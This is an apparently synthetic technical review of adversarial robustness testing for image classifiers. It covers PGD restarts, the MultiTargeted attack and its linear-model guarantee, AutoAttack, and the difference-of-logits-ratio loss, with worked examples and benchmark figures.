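# Multi-targeted attacks, diversified starting points and restart strategies in adversarial testing of image classifiers

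## What a single PGD run can miss

Adversarial testing measures how often small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture make an image classifier put it in the wrong class. A changed picture that the classifier gets wrong is called an adversarial example. Most testers look for these with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a slightly altered copy of the picture and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the model's error. A single run often fails to find an adversarial example even when one exists, which makes the model look more robust than it is. To find the missed cases, researchers repeat the search from other starting points, aim it at each wrong class separately, choose starting points that give varied model outputs, or change the quantity being maximized partway through the search.

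### The classifier and its losses

A classifier with $K$ classes turns a picture $x$ into $K$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits, and predicts the class with the largest one. The formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the picture's true label is $y$, the model errs when some logit other than $z_y$ is the largest.

The tester must also fix how far the picture may change. The usual rule allows every pixel value to move by at most $\varepsilon$, which gives the set

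$$S(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i\}.$$

This set is called the perturbation ball, although geometrically it is a cube. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, $\varepsilon$ is usually 8/255, so each colour value can rise or fall by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

"Right" and "wrong" make a step function with no slope to follow, so an attack maximizes a smoother stand-in, a loss. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give the two most common ones:

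$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{i} e^{z_i}, \qquad \text{margin} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

The inner maximization is the search for the point in the perturbation ball with the highest loss. Cross-entropy loss grows as the probability of the true class shrinks. The margin loss compares the true class only with the highest-scoring other class, and it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input.

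### One run, step by step

The version of PGD that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. A run begins at a random point of the perturbation ball. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every pixel value by a fixed step size $\alpha$ in that direction. A projection then brings any value that has left the ball back to its edge:

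$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(x^t, y))\big).$$

Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the original picture, so that it may range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 105. With a step size of 2 and a positive gradient it goes to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. There it stays until the sign of the gradient changes. The run ends after a set number of steps, or earlier if the tester checks every point on the way and one of them fools the model. (The method climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that the field has kept.)

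### From runs to robust accuracy

Measured robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. True robust accuracy is the share for which no point in the perturbation ball fools the model. A successful attack proves that its image is vulnerable, but a failed one may have missed a point that fools the model. The measured value is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) notes that such proofs often work only for networks designed with the proof in mind.

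By the same logic, an image counts as broken if any of several runs breaks it. Say one run breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70. Each run alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, and so does their average, but the model resists both runs on only 30 images. Carlini and colleagues also recommend this per-image count for combining different attacks. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which compares two attention mechanisms, shows the effect on image models. Its main results are attack success rates (the share of images that the attacked model gets wrong) averaged over several runs. Rerunning PGD with three random starts per image raised the rate on all four datasets, though the ranking of the models stayed the same.

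More runs take more computation. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measure an attack's computation as steps times restarts, which equals the number of gradient evaluations per image. Each evaluation is one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attack "with 20 restarts" here makes 20 runs in all. The unit matters because, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out, published comparisons have often given attacks unequal amounts of computation.

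Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of extra computation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained the network to resist attack and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. One run of 40 steps left an accuracy of 93.2%, and one run of 100 steps left 91.8%. Twenty runs of 40 steps (800 gradient evaluations) lowered it to 90.4%, and twenty runs of 100 steps (2,000 evaluations) to 89.3%. Nearly four images in a hundred thus survived the single 40-step run only because it used so little computation. Tests in everyday use still take few gradient evaluations. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, uses three 20-step runs from random starts, or 60 gradient evaluations per image.

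### Two ways a run fails

A PGD run can stop at a local maximum of the loss within the allowed region, even though the model still classifies that point correctly. Gowal and colleagues construct a simple example with one input number, three classes and logits that are linear in the input. Near the left end of the allowed interval, one wrong class has a higher logit than the true class. Towards the right end, the other wrong class's logit gets closer to the true class's but stays below it. The margin loss uses whichever wrong class has the higher logit, so it rises from the middle towards both ends. A run therefore succeeds if it starts in the left half and fails if it starts in the right half, which gives a random start a 50% chance of success. MultiTargeted, the attack that Gowal and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by doing a separate run for each wrong class.

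A run can also fail because the loss is misleading, with a higher value at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one. Cross-entropy allows this whenever there are more than two classes. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao et al., 2025) shows that a correctly classified point can have a cross-entropy as high as $\log K$, about 2.30 for ten classes, while a misclassified point can have one as low as $\log 2$, about 0.69. For example, if a model gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and each of nine others just under 0.099, the prediction is right but the loss is 2.21. If it gives the true class 0.48 and a single rival 0.52, the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.73. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy will prefer the correctly classified point. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) reports a measured pair of this kind on CIFAR-10.

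Even a search that finds the highest loss in the whole ball can fail, because the classifier may be correct at that point. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which the input is (0, −1) and the attacker can move it by a distance of up to 0.8. The move that maximizes cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), and the classifier is still correct there. A diagonal move of the same length, about (0.57, 0.57), causes an error. A run that checks every point on its way may find an adversarial example, but only by luck.

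The margin loss does not have this defect. Croce and Hein (2020) observe in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that its global maximum is positive if an adversarial example exists. Every point with a positive margin is adversarial. An attack can still get stuck at a local maximum, as in the three-class trap above, which uses the margin loss.

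### How much restarts recover

Let $p$ be the chance that one run from a random start breaks a given image. The value depends on the image, the model, the loss and the number of steps. Each run draws its starting point afresh, so the runs are independent, and one run fails with probability $1 - p$. All $R$ runs fail with probability $(1-p)^R$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^R.$$

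In the three-class example $p$ is 0.5, and two runs succeed with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$. Gowal and colleagues also draw a harsher version in which two runs succeed only 25% of the time, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.13. For real images $p$ can be far smaller, and the formula then behaves quite differently:

| Runs | Chance of success, p = 0.5 | Chance of success, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
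| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 75% | 2% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 18.2% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 63.4% |
| 300 | practically 100% | 95.1% |

If each run independently breaks an image with probability $p$, five runs give at least a 95% chance of success when $p = 0.5$. When $p = 0.01$, the same chance takes 299 runs, or almost 6,000 gradient evaluations at 20 steps per run. When $p$ is zero because following the loss fails from every starting point, more restarts don't help.

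A tester can easily take this slow progress to mean that the search is complete. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and a single run finds an adversarial example with probability $p = 0.5$ for 50 of them and $p = 0.01$ for ten. The other 40 have no adversarial example, so the true robust accuracy is 40%. Ten runs per image will measure 49.1% on average, and twenty runs 48.2%. Doubling the number of runs lowers the measured accuracy by less than a percentage point, and about eight of the ten hard images are still counted as robust. Gowal and colleagues saw this pattern on CIFAR-10, where ordinary PGD stagnated as they added restarts, and attributed it to images for which a random start seldom leads to an error.

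In 2017 Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at many separate local maxima with very similar cross-entropy values, so they conjectured that PGD comes close to the strongest possible first-order attack (one that uses only gradients). They expected a network that withstands PGD to withstand every other first-order attack.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that lengthening a single PGD run to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 test images and got 52.9%. The standard error for a sample of that size is about 1.6 points, so part of the gap may be chance. The attack took 100,000 gradient evaluations for each image that survived. In the same year, Carlini and colleagues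 considered at least 10 random starts effective. Methods such as output-diversified initialization (ODI), from Tashiro and colleagues, choose starting points by their effect on the logits to try to raise $p$ instead of adding more runs.

### Defended models and standard attacks

Most models in this literature are adversarially trained. Mądry and colleagues replace each training image with an attacked version and adjust the network's weights to classify that version correctly, so training minimizes the same loss that the inner maximization raises. Their CIFAR-10 model, trained against 7-step PGD, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% after a 20-step attack.

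Other defences appear to work only because of gradient masking. The model's gradients give no useful direction, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference relied on gradient masking, and judged that adversarial training did not. One sign of masking is that random sampling of the ball finds errors that a gradient attack missed. Large logits alone can cause masking. When $p_y$ is almost 1, the cross-entropy gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and multiplying all logits by a large constant produces this state without changing any prediction. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu (2025) traces overestimates of robustness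 to such underflow and rounding.

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at checkpoints that grow closer together. It halves the step size and returns to the best point found if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. The large early steps explore the ball before smaller ones refine the best point. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step variants of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

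AutoAttack, the standard test suite, runs four attacks: APGD on cross-entropy; APGD-T, which aims APGD at nine wrong classes in turn; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error; and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. One CIFAR-10 defence with vanishing gradients had a robust accuracy of 79.67% against APGD on cross-entropy alone and 40.22% against the full suite.

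## Attacking each wrong class separately

Gowal and colleagues, then at DeepMind, published the MultiTargeted attack in October 2019. Instead of the margin loss, each run maximizes the logit of one chosen wrong class minus the logit of the true class. The next run targets a different wrong class.

Attacks on a logit difference predate the work of Gowal and colleagues. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set up a public leaderboard, *MNIST Challenge*, for attacks on their digit classifier. A May 2018 entry by Samarth Gupta maximizes a logit difference for a single "optimally chosen" label. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 88.85%, compared with 89.62% for 50 ordinary runs of 100 steps. Gowal and colleagues instead cycle through all the labels, and they worked out when this is certain to succeed.

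### One class per run

For a picture $x$ with true label $y$, MultiTargeted begins with the list of wrong classes, $\mathcal{T} = \{1, \dots, K\} \setminus \{y\}$. A run with target $t$ maximizes

$$L_t(x') = z_t(x') - z_y(x'),$$

where $z(x')$ are the logits for the changed picture $x'$. For each image the procedure is:

1. Take the next class $t$ from the list, returning to the top when the list runs out.
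2. Pick a random point in the perturbation ball.
3. Compute the gradient of $L_t$ with respect to the pixels, let the optimizer turn it into a move, and project the result back into the ball.
4. Check the model's prediction. If it is wrong, keep the picture and stop.
5. Otherwise repeat steps 3 and 4 until the run has used up its steps, then go back to step 1 until no runs remain.

Any wrong prediction counts as a success at step 4. If a run targets "cat" for a picture of a dog and the model predicts "horse", the attack succeeds. The targets only guide the search, and MultiTargeted competes with untargeted attacks.

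The optimizer is Adam, which engineers mostly use to train networks. For each pixel value, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, divides the average gradient by the root of the average square, and multiplies by a step size. The length of a step therefore depends little on how steep the loss is. Gowal and colleagues set the step size to 0.1 for the first half of the run, 0.01 for the next quarter and 0.001 for the last. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 ball is 16/255, or about 0.063, across, so one early step can move a pixel value from one edge to the other.

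Adam gave the most consistent results of the optimizers tested and was less sensitive to step size than the sign rule. The sign rule did better in some cases, for instance on models with saturating activations such as the sigmoid.

The attack divides its runs evenly among the wrong classes. With 180 runs on a ten-class model, each of the nine gets 20. A full round on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, would take 999 runs, so Gowal and colleagues attacked only the few wrong classes with the highest logits.

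### Which class the gradient follows

Cross-entropy, the margin loss and MultiTargeted all use the same $K-1$ logit differences, but combine them in different ways. Differentiating the cross-entropy formula, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$\nabla\,\text{cross-entropy} = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla (z_i - z_y).$$

A cross-entropy run follows a weighted sum of the logit-difference gradients for all wrong classes, with each gradient weighted by the probability of its class. The margin loss uses only the gradient for the highest-scoring wrong class and reselects that class at every step. MultiTargeted also uses one gradient but keeps its target fixed for the whole run.

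Maximizing cross-entropy follows a mixture of the wrong classes' gradients, and parts of those gradients can cancel. In the two-dimensional example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the sideways parts of the two wrong classes' gradients point in opposite directions, so the mixture points straight up and the prediction stays correct. Attacking each wrong class separately avoids this cancellation, and the search reaches the diagonal move that causes an error.

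The margin loss does not mix gradients, but its target can change during a run. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) found in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* that with APGD on the margin loss, the target changed at least once for only 1.36% of CIFAR-10 images. For nearly every image, then, such a run is in effect a targeted attack on the wrong class that scored highest at the starting point.

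Yamamura and colleagues compared APGD with their own attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), which adds a multiple of the previous search direction to each new gradient and so moves further between steps. ACG changed its target on 42.47% of images, and 2.14 times per image on average. It also broke some images that APGD had failed to break, which made up 0.68% of all attacked images. The two attacks ended on different classes for 96.14% of these images, but for only 6.18% of the images that both broke. ACG differs from APGD in more than its choice of class, so we can't be sure that the change of class caused the extra successes. Still, these results suggest that APGD fails on many images because it moves toward an unpromising class.

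A fixed target need not be the best one. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) studies attacks that use only a model's outputs, not its gradients. Its method runs such an attack without a target for a short while, then fixes one wrong class as the target. If that class remains the strongest competitor, the attack then does nearly the same thing as one on the margin loss. The method closed almost the whole gap to an attack given the best target beforehand. It often chose a different class, but any class that the model can be made to predict was good enough.

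### A worked example

The trap in the margin loss is easiest to follow with numbers. Take an input consisting of one number, which the attacker may change by any $d$ between −1 and 1. There are two wrong classes, with logit differences

$$L_1(d) = 0.5d - 0.6, \qquad L_2(d) = -d - 0.6.$$

The margin loss is the larger of the two.

| Change $d$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
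| −1 | −1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | wrong |
| −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | wrong |
| −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | right |
| 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | right |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | right |
| 1 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −0.1 | right |

Class 1 never overtakes the true class, because $L_1$ is at most −0.1. Class 2 overtakes it when $d$ is below −0.6. The margin loss is lowest at $d = 0$ and rises on both sides, so it has local maxima at $d = -1$ and $d = 1$, but only the one at $d = -1$ is adversarial.

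Suppose a run on the margin loss starts at $d = 0.4$ and moves by 0.25 per step. Class 1 is the leading wrong class there and $L_1$ rises to the right, so the run goes to 0.65, to 0.9 and then to 1, where the projection stops it. The model is still correct. A run on $L_2$ from the same starting point moves left to 0.15, −0.1, −0.35, −0.6 and −0.85, where the logit difference is 0.25 and the model is wrong. This run crosses $d = 0$, the lowest point of the margin loss, which an attack that climbs the margin loss in small steps never crosses.

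A uniformly random start lies to the left of zero half the time, so two runs on the margin loss succeed 75% of the time. Two targeted runs, one per wrong class, always succeed, because the run on $L_2$ reaches $d = -1$ from every starting point, even if the run on $L_1$, which ends at $d = 1$, fails.

Cross-entropy moves the valley but doesn't remove it. In this example the loss is $\log(1 + e^{L_1} + e^{L_2})$, which is lowest where $0.5\,e^{L_1} = e^{L_2}$, at $d = \tfrac{2}{3}\log 2 \approx 0.46$. About 73% of starts are to the left of that point and succeed, so at least one of two runs succeeds with a probability of about 93%. This is better than with the margin loss only because class 2 has the steeper slope here, and therefore more weight in the gradient.

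### The theorem for linear models

Gowal and colleagues prove that the example follows from a general result. Suppose that the set $S$ of allowed inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose also that the logits are linear on $S$, meaning that $z(x') = Wx' + b$ for every $x'$ in $S$, with a fixed matrix $W$ and vector $b$. Then MultiTargeted needs at most $K - 1$ runs, one for each wrong class, to find the point of $S$ with the highest margin loss. It therefore finds an adversarial example if $S$ contains one.

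The proof has two parts. The margin loss is the largest of the logit differences, and the order of two maximizations does not matter:

$$\max_{x' \in S}\ \max_{t \ne y} L_t(x') \;=\; \max_{t \ne y}\ \max_{x' \in S} L_t(x').$$

It is therefore enough to maximize each $L_t$ separately and take the best result.

It remains to show that ascent on a single $L_t$ cannot stop too early. Since the logits are linear, so is their difference: $L_t(x') = (w_t - w_y) \cdot x' + b_t - b_y$, where $w_t$ is row $t$ of $W$. Suppose a run stopped at a local maximum $u$ although some other point $v$ in $S$ had a higher value. By convexity, every point $u + \lambda(v - u)$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 also lies in $S$, and linearity gives

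$$L_t\big(u + \lambda (v - u)\big) = L_t(u) + \lambda \big(L_t(v) - L_t(u)\big) > L_t(u)$$

for every $\lambda > 0$. With a tiny $\lambda$ this is a point right next to $u$ with a higher loss, so $u$ was not a local maximum after all. Every run therefore ends at the true maximum of its own logit difference. The largest of the $K-1$ final values is the maximum of the margin loss, which is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists.

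The same argument fails for the margin loss. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so it can have separate local maxima at the edges of $S$, and the one that ascent reaches depends on where it starts. Cross-entropy has the same problem, since it is also convex when the logits are linear.

Let $u$ be a local maximum of the margin loss and $t$ the wrong class that leads there. The margin loss is never below $L_t$, and the two are equal at $u$. No point near $u$ can then have a higher $L_t$, so $u$ is a local maximum of $L_t$ and, by the proof above, a global one. Every local maximum of the margin loss is therefore the global maximum of one of its linear pieces. In a ten-class model, these maxima have at most nine different values, and nine targeted runs, one per wrong class, reach all of them. Ordinary PGD reaches one of these maxima at random and may repeatedly reach the same useless one.

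If the network were exactly linear inside the usual perturbation ball, $L_t$ would reach its maximum at the corner $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_t - w_y)$, clipped to the valid pixel range. One sign-gradient step of length $2\varepsilon$ would reach that corner from any starting point. Nine gradient evaluations, one for each wrong class, would then be enough to determine whether any perturbation in the ball causes a ten-class image to be misclassified.

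### Where the guarantee stops

Real networks are not exactly linear inside the ball. The convexity assumption holds for pixel perturbations, because a cube is convex. The theorem also requires a run for every wrong class, with enough steps in each run to reach its maximum.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the 2019 theorem covers only linear functions, and they prove a version for any classifier. Their version uses the pair of wrong class and allowed input that gives the largest logit difference. If that difference is positive, the input is adversarial. Otherwise, no adversarial example exists for the image.

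Their result is more general because it assumes that the exact maximum for each class has already been found. It then amounts to exchanging the two maximizations, which is valid for any function. In a deep network, gradient ascent on a single logit difference can also get stuck. The proposition alone does not favour separate runs, since the exact global maximum of the margin loss would work equally well. The case for separate runs depends on how easily ascent finds each maximum, and linearity affects this. Robey and colleagues also make the practical argument that each logit difference is smooth wherever the network is, whereas the margin loss has a kink wherever the leading wrong class changes.

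Gowal and colleagues extend their reasoning to deep networks by considering the set of all logit vectors that inputs in the ball can produce. They argue that the linear analysis applies again when this set is convex, and that nobody can prove MultiTargeted is better when it is not. This argument is less rigorous than the theorem because PGD moves through pixels, not logits. If a logit difference rises, dips and rises again along a line, it covers an unbroken, and therefore convex, range of values, but the dip can still trap a run.

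They also give an example in which MultiTargeted does worse than ordinary PGD on the margin loss. The classifier is linear, with a two-dimensional input and three classes, but the set of allowed inputs is not convex, and the worst-case input is in its top right corner. PGD reaches that corner from a larger part of the set than MultiTargeted does. In a second drawing, they shift the input slightly, and MultiTargeted does better.

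A smaller example in one dimension shows how targeting an impossible class wastes a run when the starting point decides the outcome. Let the allowed changes be the two separate intervals from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, with logit differences $d - 0.9$ for class 1 and $-0.1d - 0.6$ for class 2. The model misclassifies the input only when $d$ is above 0.9. In the right-hand interval class 1 leads, so a run on the margin loss climbs to $d = 1$ and succeeds. The left-hand interval contains no errors, and a run with small steps cannot cross the gap. Each run on the margin loss therefore succeeds if it starts on the right, which happens half the time, so at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one of its two runs on class 2, which cannot succeed from any starting point, so it has only one chance to start on the right and succeeds 50% of the time.

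### A million random classifiers

To see how often the trap occurs by chance, Gowal and colleagues drew a million linear classifiers with one input number, choosing every weight and bias uniformly between −1 and 1. The original input was 0, the attacker could move it by up to 1, and the true class was the one with the highest logit at 0. They looked at the classifiers for which an adversarial example existed.

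With three classes and two runs, ordinary PGD succeeded 96.16% of the time. MultiTargeted is certain to succeed, as the theorem requires.

Gowal and colleagues call a wrong class confusing if its logit exceeds the true class's logit for some allowed input. Ordinary PGD always succeeded when there were two confusing classes, but only 92.39% of the time when there was one. The worked example shows why. If both wrong classes can overtake the true one at the same end of the interval, the margin loss rises towards that end from everywhere. If they do so at opposite ends, both peaks are adversarial. A run fails only if a class that isn't confusing forms a peak of its own. The two percentages also imply that about half of the vulnerable classifiers had a single confusing class.

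Gowal and colleagues repeated the simulation with more classes, always giving ordinary PGD as many runs as there were wrong classes. Ordinary PGD succeeded less often when there were fewer confusing classes. A well-defended classifier should have few confusing classes, so ordinary PGD ought to overestimate robustness most on well-defended models, where the measurement matters most.

Such a simulation cannot show how large the effect is for photographs, because it has one input dimension instead of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, and its random weights do not resemble those of a trained network.

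### Trained models at equal cost

In the tests on trained models, Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of gradient evaluations. They tuned ordinary PGD separately for each model, trying different optimizers, losses and step sizes, including MultiTargeted's step-size schedule, and kept the best variant. They did not tune MultiTargeted, so any bias in the comparison should favour ordinary PGD.

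| Model | Allowed change per pixel | Evaluations per image | Robust accuracy, tuned PGD | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 180,000 | 88.49% | 88.89% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
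| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues, same size | 0.3 | 180,000 | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues, small | 0.3 | 180,000 | 74.13% | 73.56% |

On CIFAR-10, each attack used 180,000 evaluations. Ordinary PGD made 180 runs of 1,000 steps, and MultiTargeted made 20 such runs for each of the nine wrong classes. The differences of 0.46 and 0.63 percentage points between them amount to 46 and 63 of the 10,000 test images. These differences are small, but it is hard to find adversarial examples for the missed images any other way. Compared with all the attacks combined, MultiTargeted missed two images on each of the two CIFAR-10 models, while ordinary PGD missed 48 and 65.

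Results on the TRADES model show how the gain from MultiTargeted compares with the gains from tuning and extra computation. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. Its public leaderboard listed 56.53% accuracy under a 1,000-step attack with the sign rule and cross-entropy. Tuned PGD with 20 runs of 50 steps, which also takes 1,000 evaluations, lowered this to 54.05%. Using 180 times as much computation lowered it to 53.70%, and switching to MultiTargeted with that same amount of computation lowered it to 53.07%. Tuning and restarts thus removed about 2.5 points without extra computation, and the change of loss removed nearly twice as much as the 180-fold increase in computation.

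More restarts could not close the gap, because ordinary PGD had stagnated. On four CIFAR-10 models, MultiTargeted with one restart for each of the nine wrong classes was stronger than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. AutoAttack, which includes targeted runs, later gave almost the same values as MultiTargeted. The RobustBench leaderboard lists the AutoAttack values as 44.04% and 53.08%.

On ImageNet, the choice of attack changed the comparison between two models from Xie and colleagues, a standard 152-layer network and a version with additional blocks that remove noise from its internal features. Both had been adversarially trained against changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. The version with denoising blocks looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were on a par under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising blocks leave the model with fewer confusing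 classes, which is when ordinary PGD missed most in their simulation.

They add that this need not contradict the original claim. Xie and colleagues measured robustness against attacks that must produce one randomly chosen class, which is harder for the attacker than causing any error at all. A model can become more robust to these targeted attacks without becoming more robust to untargeted ones.

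The result was reversed on MNIST. With 1.8 million gradient evaluations per image, ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model to 88.21%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 88.43%. The gap narrowed from 0.40 points at a tenth of that budget to 0.22 points as each class received more runs. MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on only one of the three MNIST models, the small network, which also behaves most linearly near its test images. Gowal and colleagues attribute the reversal to this difference in linearity.

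Because neither loss is always better, they also combined them in an attack called PGD+MT. On a ten-class model, it cycles through ten losses, the nine logit differences and then the margin loss, each time from a new random start. The additional loss increased computation by 11% but hardly helped. The combined attack reduced accuracy to 44.03% on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, fooling it on two more images than MultiTargeted alone, and to 53.07% on TRADES, which was no improvement. On MNIST it reduced accuracy to 88.36%. The MNIST leaderboard lists this figure under the name MultiTargeted, although properly tuned plain PGD did better in the same paper.

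Newer experiments support the CIFAR-10 result. Robey and colleagues ran a per-class attack on nine strong CIFAR-10 models, with only 30 steps for each wrong class, or 270 gradient evaluations per image. It left robust accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack did, though AutoAttack needs far more computation. APGD-T with the same 30 steps did as well or slightly better on all nine models, so the choice of optimizer seems to matter little once each wrong class is attacked separately.

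*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) compares targeted and untargeted attacks on current defended networks. The untargeted attack used APGD on a rescaled margin loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 68.23% under this attack and 67.29% under APGD-T, the targeted attack. Across six models on four datasets, all with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, robust accuracy was 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points lower under the targeted attack. Adding the untargeted attack to the targeted one lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.05 points. The targeted attack took five to seven times as long as the untargeted one.

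## Choosing which wrong classes to attack

Running a separate attack on each wrong class is practical on CIFAR-10, where each image has nine, but an image has 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. At 100 steps per run, attacking every wrong class takes 900 gradient evaluations for each image that survives on CIFAR-10, 9,900 on CIFAR-100 and 99,900 on ImageNet. If a model withstands the attack on 3,000 ImageNet images, those images alone take about 300 million evaluations. Testers therefore attack only a few wrong classes and need a rule for picking them.

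### Ranking the classes on the clean image

The usual rule is to run the unaltered picture through the model once and sort the wrong classes by logit. This takes no gradients. Sorting by probability gives the same order, because a higher logit always means a higher probability. Gowal and colleagues keep the top $T$ classes:

$$\mathcal{T} = \{t \ne y : \text{fewer than } T \text{ wrong classes have a logit above } z_t(x)\}.$$

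For each short list of $T$ target classes, MultiTargeted made 20 runs of 200 steps per target, and tuned PGD made $20T$ runs of the same length, so both attacks took the same number of steps. With only two targets, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy more than PGD did on all three ImageNet models and on three of four CIFAR-10 models (the exception was the model of Mądry and colleagues).

APGD-T, the targeted attack in AutoAttack, makes one 100-step run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image, whatever the dataset. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves out 90 on CIFAR-100 and 990 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein had a stronger reason to fix the number of targets for FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that looks for the smallest adversarial change. Untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much time and memory on datasets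 with many classes.

Attacking nine target classes usually beat untargeted runs, even on datasets where nine was a small share of the classes. Croce and Hein compared APGD-T with five untargeted runs of APGD on the same kind of loss. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. It lowered robust accuracy from 32.0% to 27.7% on one ImageNet model, and from 31.66% to 28.48% and 20.25% to 18.98% on two CIFAR-100 models. However, it used more computation, with 900 evaluations against 500, and it was weaker on six of nine MNIST models.

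### The difference of logits ratio

APGD-T maximizes a rescaled logit difference. Croce and Hein designed this loss after testing the CIFAR-10 defence with vanishing gradients mentioned earlier. Nearly every component of that model's cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and dividing all the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD give a much more accurate result.

A classifier's decision depends only on the order of its logits. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves that order alone. Cross-entropy and the margin loss do not change when a constant is added, but both change when the logits are multiplied. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) stays the same in either case:

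$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ list the classes from the highest logit to the lowest. For a correctly classified picture the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, and it is positive only when the model is wrong. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because the second would make the ratio exactly 1 for every correctly classified picture, and the attack would have no slope to follow.

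If the logits are 10, 5 and 0, with the true class first, the margin loss is −5 and the DLR loss is −0.5. At another point in the ball, the logits might be 1, 0.5 and 0. The margin loss rises to −0.5 there, but the DLR loss is unchanged because the wrong class is no closer to overtaking the true class relative to the spread of the logits. An attack on the margin loss can therefore spend its steps moving to points where all the logits are small. A scale factor that is the same at every point does not harm an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, unless the numbers become too large or too small for the computer to represent.

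For a chosen target $t$ the formula becomes

$$\text{targeted DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac12 (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The average of the third and fourth logits replaces the third, since otherwise the loss would be constant whenever the target itself ranked third.

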